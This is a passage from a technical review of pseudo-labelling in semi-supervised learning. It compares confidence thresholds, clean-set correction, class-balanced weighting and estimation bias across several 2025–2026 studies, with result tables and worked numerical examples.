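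Removing the confident predictions that CoVar rejected raised accuracy by 1.7 points, so a group of high-confidence predictions can contain harmful ones that can't be identified from their maximum probabilities. CoVar's gains over other recent methods were smaller. On CIFAR-100 with 25 labelled images per class, its error rate was 32.44%, compared with 32.47% for the best rival. It added about 24% to the training time in the pixel-labelling test.

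The variance of the other classes' probabilities comes from the same prediction as the confidence, so it tells us more about that prediction but gives no independent evidence that the label is right. If a network has memorised a wrong label and gives it 0.98, with 0.01 for each of two other classes, the variance is zero and the prediction looks ideal. The method can't help with question-passage links, because there is only one other class and the variance is always zero.

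Tran and Li used the spread across repeated runs with random parts of the model switched off. This measure has a similar limit, because a mistake that every version has learned produces almost no spread.

### What a small clean set adds

Zhu and colleagues compared several of these signals on tasks labelled by rules. Their own method, MSR, uses clean examples to correct the teacher, in three steps:

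1. A copy of the student takes one training step on the teacher's soft labels.
2. The program measures the copy's loss on clean examples and adjusts the teacher's parameters to lower it.
3. The real student trains on the adjusted teacher's confident labels, and the program discards the copy.

The results below are accuracies for classifying sentiment in Yelp reviews, question types in TREC and news topics in Hausa, and F1 for finding names in CoNLL-03. All methods could use the clean set to decide when to stop training.

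| Signal used during training | Yelp | TREC | Hausa | CoNLL-03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training on the rules' labels) | 87.7 | 66.8 | 46.1 | 69.2 |
| Confidence (COSINE) | 95.5 | 82.6 | 49.7 | 70.6 |
| Spread across random versions (UST) | 91.2 | 77.2 | 47.7 | 69.5 |
| Clean set, used to weight examples (L2R) | 93.3 | 83.4 | 55.7 | 79.2 |
| Clean set, used to correct the teacher (MSR) | 95.0 | 94.8 | 59.1 | 88.4 |
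| True labels for all the data | 96.9 | 96.7 | 81.6 | 92.3 |

On Yelp, where the first teacher was good, the confidence filter did best among the methods that didn't use full labels. On Hausa and CoNLL-03, confidence and spread barely improved on plain training, while both uses of the clean set gave large gains. Correcting the teacher worked better than weighting, probably because it can replace a wrong label with the right one, while weighting can only reduce or remove the wrong label's influence.

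MSR also made confidence useful again. Its more confident predictions were more accurate, and removing its confidence filter lowered average accuracy on the classification tasks by 1.1 points. Confidence can therefore be a good filter once outside evidence has corrected the model.

The clean sets ranged from 189 to 12,000 examples, although MSR still did well on TREC and CoNLL-03 with only 100. The comparison doesn't include a model trained directly on the clean examples, which would be a simpler use of the same labels. MSR is also slow to train because adjusting the teacher requires second derivatives.

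A clean set can also choose the threshold for any score. Uzunoğlu and colleagues check a sample from the target data, count the errors among the n examples above a possible threshold, and calculate an upper limit for the true noise rate:

measured noise rate + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. They choose the lowest threshold whose limit is at most 10%. In their test, this kept 16.1% of the data, and the actual noise rate stayed below 10%.

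With δ = 0.05, the formula's added term is 0.122 for 100 checked examples, so even a sample with no errors can't guarantee that noise is at most 10%. That guarantee requires 150 examples with no errors, or 500 with at most 22. Strictly speaking, trying many thresholds on the same sample requires a larger margin.

The guarantee covers only the average noise rate. Suppose that 160 of the 8,000 confident links in the running example share one mistake. A random sample of 150 would contain about three of them, too few to reveal a pattern, and a model trained on all 8,000 could still learn the mistake.

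## What is lost when uncertain links count for less?

Discounting uncertain links can fail even when almost all the remaining labels are correct. A model is usually confident about examples it already handles well, so it learns little from them. Uncertain examples include cases near the boundary between two classes and members of rare classes, where the model often has the most to learn.

### Accurate labels that teach little

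Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, sorted photographs of the sky into seven classes, such as clear sky, cirrus and mixed cloud. They trained the final layers of a pretrained network on human labels for 1% to 40% of 10,000 images. The network then labelled the rest, and they trained it for a second round on the human labels plus its own labels with a confidence of at least 0.95. A control network took the same number of extra training steps using only the human labels.

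| Images with human labels | Share of the rest accepted | Accepted labels that were right | Test accuracy, control | Test accuracy with pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.5% | 94.6% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| 3% | 43.9% | 97.4% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| 5% | 53.9% | 96.6% | 70.9% | 70.6% |
| 10% | 57.9% | 97.6% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 20% | 63.1% | 97.3% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| 40% | 66.6% | 97.7% | 73.5% | 73.3% |

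Compared with extra training steps alone, the pseudo-labels changed accuracy by between −0.65 and +0.12 percentage points. At 1%, the extra steps alone raised accuracy from 63.5% to 65.0%, while training with the pseudo-labels raised it to 64.6%. Without the control, that rise would have made the pseudo-labels seem useful.

Human labels for all 10,000 images gave 73.5%, so there was nothing left to gain at 40%. At 1%, more than 3,000 nearly perfect labels didn't help, even though there was plenty of room for improvement.

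The gradient formula suggests why. At 1%, the accepted labels had an average confidence of 0.984, and a hard label at that confidence gives a gradient of only −0.016. At a confidence of 0.6, the gradient would be −0.4, 25 times as strong. Confident labels may also be more useful than the experiment showed, because it used no altered copies of the images. FixMatch, a standard method for training with few labels, takes the label from a lightly altered image and trains on a heavily altered copy, where the model is usually less certain.

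The threshold also favoured some classes. At 1%, it accepted 71.5% of the clear-sky images but only 4.3% of the mixed-cloud ones. Mixed cloud is probably harder because it looks like several other classes at once. Rarity wasn't the only cause, since altocumulus made up just 7% of the images and 43% of those were accepted.

In another test, Bou Dagher and colleagues selected images for human labelling by picking those on which the network was least confident. With 40% of the images labelled, this raised the F1 score for mixed cloud from 0.38 to 0.51, while overall accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 73.3%. The uncertain images contained useful information about mixed cloud, the hardest class, at least when people labelled them.

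### Cases near the boundary

Suppose a single feature determines whether a passage answers its question, and the true cut-off is 0.5. If training keeps only passages below 0.2 or above 0.8, every cut-off between those values fits the data equally well, and only the discarded passages could narrow the range.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, checked whether thresholds discard images near class boundaries in practice. They used FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 200 labelled images. They divided each image's distance from the average features of its own class by its distance from those of the nearest other class. A ratio of 1 puts an image roughly on the boundary between the two classes. The median ratio was 0.985 for rejected images and 0.425 for accepted ones.

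Their remedy leaves the threshold alone and works on the rejected images:

1. A small extra network proposes a corrected soft label for each rejected image and scores how useful it would be.
2. The program trains this network through trial updates, as in the methods that learn weights, and checks them on human-labelled and high-confidence images.
3. The highest-scoring 20% to 50% of rejected images return to training with their corrected labels.

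Jiang and colleagues added this to five existing methods in six settings each. The average error rate fell in all 30 cases, by 0.02 to 4.97 percentage points, with a mean of 1.49. Many of these gains are smaller than the variation between the three runs in each case, so the consistent improvement across cases is better evidence than any single result.

They also tested the parts separately on CIFAR-100 with 100 labels. The table gives error rates for two of the methods, FreeMatch and RegMixMatch.

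| Treatment of rejected images | FreeMatch | RegMixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 38.1% | 39.6% |
| Return selected images with their original pseudo-labels | 38.3% | 44.5% |
| Return random images with corrected labels | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Return selected images with corrected labels | 34.9% | 38.0% |

Training on the images with their original pseudo-labels was worse than discarding them, so the threshold was right to exclude those labels. Lowering the threshold didn't help much either. In a test with another method, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy on boundary images from 33.3% to 34.2%, while selection and correction raised it to 46.1%. The boundary images were chosen using the original model's features, which might favour any other model, but the model with the lower threshold gained almost nothing from that.

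### Rare classes

A rare class can lose most of its influence if the miner gives its links lower confidence. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 links in the running example involve legal questions, and 400 of these have a confidence of 0.6. The legal links then average 0.66, compared with 0.85 for the others.

| Weight | Legal links' share of the training weight |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5.0% |
| c | 3.9% |
| 2c − 1 | 2.4% |
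| Drop the uncertain links | 1.3% |

Dropping the uncertain links cuts the legal class's share by three-quarters. If the miner is calibrated, dropping them also discards 240 of the 330 correct legal links. The next model learns less about legal questions, so it will probably be even less confident about them when it labels new data.

If the engineer knows which links are legal, they can fix this by dividing each weight by the average weight in its class. Under 2c − 1, the legal links then get a weight of 2.5 at confidence 0.9 and 0.625 at 0.6. Their share returns to 5%, and confident links still count four times as much as uncertain ones. The effective noise rate of the whole dataset rises only from 11.8% to 12.1%.

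Guo, Huang and Li (2026), in *When Noise Meets Long-Tail*, adjust the threshold instead. Their task is to assign a class to every pixel of an image, including noisy sonar images in which some objects are rare. In their analysis, a fixed threshold rejected 17.8% of predictions for rare classes and 9.5% for common ones. They replaced it with a separate threshold for each class:

threshold = base − 0.1 × (1 − accuracy) + 0.05 × (predicted share / true share − 1)

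The accuracy and the true share come from the labelled images, and the predicted share comes from the unlabelled ones. Suppose the base is 0.95, and the model gets 60% of a class right and predicts that class half as often as it should. The threshold is then 0.95 − 0.04 − 0.025 = 0.885. If the model predicts a class too often, the last term raises the threshold instead, which a rule based only on the model's confidence can't do.

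With these thresholds, the rejection rate was 10.4% for both groups. The overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 50.0% to 73.9% for rare classes and from 72.8% to 75.4% for common ones, but Guo and colleagues report that the overall figure rose only from 58.8% to 61.9%. The overall 61.9% can't be an average of the two groups, because it is lower than the new figure for either. Either some other classes got worse or the figures come from different measurements, which is a reason for some caution about the 24-point gain for rare classes.

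A class can also be underrepresented in pseudo-labels without being rare in the data. *A Multi-View Consistency Framework with Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that mistakes many calendars for notebooks, so its pseudo-labels contain too many notebooks even when the training data are balanced. The paper's correction lowers the scores of classes with high average confidence. At a strength of 1, it amounts to dividing each probability by the class's average confidence and renormalising. If the averages are 0.9 for notebooks and 0.5 for calendars, a prediction of 0.6 "notebook" and 0.4 "calendar" becomes 0.45 and 0.55. This can correct the label of a misclassified calendar, but it can also cause a real notebook to be labelled a calendar.

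### Biased estimates from thresholded labels

Researchers also use a classifier's labels to estimate statistics, and applying a threshold to its probabilities can bias those estimates even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a disease adds £100 to a person's yearly medical spending, but researchers only have a classifier's probability that each person has it. The probability is 0.9 for a third of people, 0.6 for another third and 0.1 for the rest. The three groups' average extra spending is £90, £60 and £10.

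With a threshold of 0.5, the first two groups count as ill. They spend £75 extra on average and the third group £10, so the estimated effect is £65 instead of £100. A threshold of 0.8 lowers the estimate to £55. The people it counts as ill are more likely to be ill, but it moves everyone with a 60% chance of illness into the healthy group. Using the probabilities directly gives the correct £100, because spending rises by £10 for each 0.1 increase in probability.

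Kurbucz (2026), in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding*, derives the general formula. The analysis may also control for other variables, such as age. Let the soft residual be the probability minus its average among people with the same control variables, and let the hard residual be the same difference for the 0-or-1 label. With enough data, the estimated coefficient approaches κ times the true one, where

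κ = E[hard residual × soft residual] / E[hard residual²]

In the disease example, which has no control variables, κ is 0.65 for the lower threshold and 0.55 for the higher one. The formula holds only if the probabilities are calibrated for every combination of control variables, not just on average. In simulations with a true coefficient of 1, a threshold of 0.5 gave an average estimate of 0.251, close to the predicted 0.248. A threshold of 0.9 gave 0.148, compared with a predicted 0.172. Using the probabilities directly gave about 1.

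Another option is to drop the uncertain people altogether. In the disease example, this raises the estimate to £80 but leaves a third fewer people. In the simulations, a strict threshold of 0.95 left only 57 of 3,000 examples on average, and the mean squared error was 456 times as large as with the probabilities. Kurbucz's formula also predicts the bias poorly here once the threshold reaches 0.65. At 0.75, it implies a squared bias of 0.23, but the measured value was 0.001.

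Kurbucz proposes a check that an analyst can run before choosing a method:

1. Predict the classifier's probability from the control variables and calculate the soft residuals.
2. Average their squares. This number, V*, is zero if the control variables fully determine the probability, and then the probability can't reveal the effect.
3. Calculate κ for each threshold under consideration.
4. If using the probabilities would give a larger standard error than a regression on the labelled examples alone, use only the labelled examples. Otherwise, use the probabilities if κ is far from 1. If κ is close to 1, a threshold does little harm.

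On real census data, the simplest method, using only the labelled examples, had the lowest error. Kurbucz estimated how many more years of education high earners have than other people, after controlling for age, sex and working hours. The full data give a difference of 2.02 years. With known incomes for 2,000 people, the mean squared error was 0.02 using the labelled examples alone, 0.05 when probabilities were converted to labels at a threshold of 0.5, and 1.47 when the probabilities were used directly. Using the probabilities directly overestimated the difference by 1.2 years.

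Kurbucz attributes this to difficulty in modelling the control variables. Another likely cause is that the classifier also used occupation, which is linked to education even among people with similar incomes. The derivation assumes no such link. The check could miss this problem because a standard error doesn't measure bias.

### When keeping only confident examples helps

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) reports clear gains from training on confident examples. In its experiments, a weak teacher labels images for a stronger pretrained student, and the data contain a misleading pattern. For example, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Birds on the other background form a minority group, 5% of the original training set. Either the teacher's or the student's data have this imbalance, and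 the other set is balanced.

After the student had learned from the teacher's labels, Liu and colleagues trained it again on the examples it was most confident about, using generalised cross-entropy. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, models and imbalance. Retraining on only the confident examples worked 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points better than retraining on all examples with the same loss, so the gain didn't come only from extra training. On the bird photographs with a biased teacher, selecting confident examples also raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 8.6 points.

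Their theory offers an explanation. If the minority group makes up a share l of the teacher's data and u of the student's, and the two models represent the groups very differently, the student's error from the misleading pattern is proportional to (u − l)². When the minority is 5% of the teacher's data and 50% of the student's, this is (0.50 − 0.05)² = 0.2025. If selecting confident examples cut the minority's share of the student's data to 20%, it would fall to 0.0225, a ninth as much. Liu and colleagues found that the confident examples did include a smaller share of the minority group. The selection therefore helped partly by removing minority-group examples, which is what thresholds are usually criticised for.

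This result probably differs from the others because of how often the discarded labels are right. In the sky photographs, 66% to 73% of the rejected labels were correct, so the threshold discarded mostly good labels. A teacher that has learned to judge birds by their background will mislabel many of the birds on the other background. If most labels in that group are wrong, the majority condition fails, and the student does better without them. The results on boundary images also fit this explanation, since the rejected images did harm with their original labels and helped once the labels were corrected.

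The source of the labels probably matters too. The sky network trained on its own confident predictions, while the bird student's selection drew on two models, combining a teacher's labels with the student's own confidence. No study here varies the accuracy of the discarded labels while holding everything else fixed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

Before dropping rejected mined links, it may help to check some from each class by hand. Of the 400 uncertain legal links, 240 (60%) are correct, which is a reason to keep them at a reduced weight. If only 40% were correct, relabeling or dropping them would be better.
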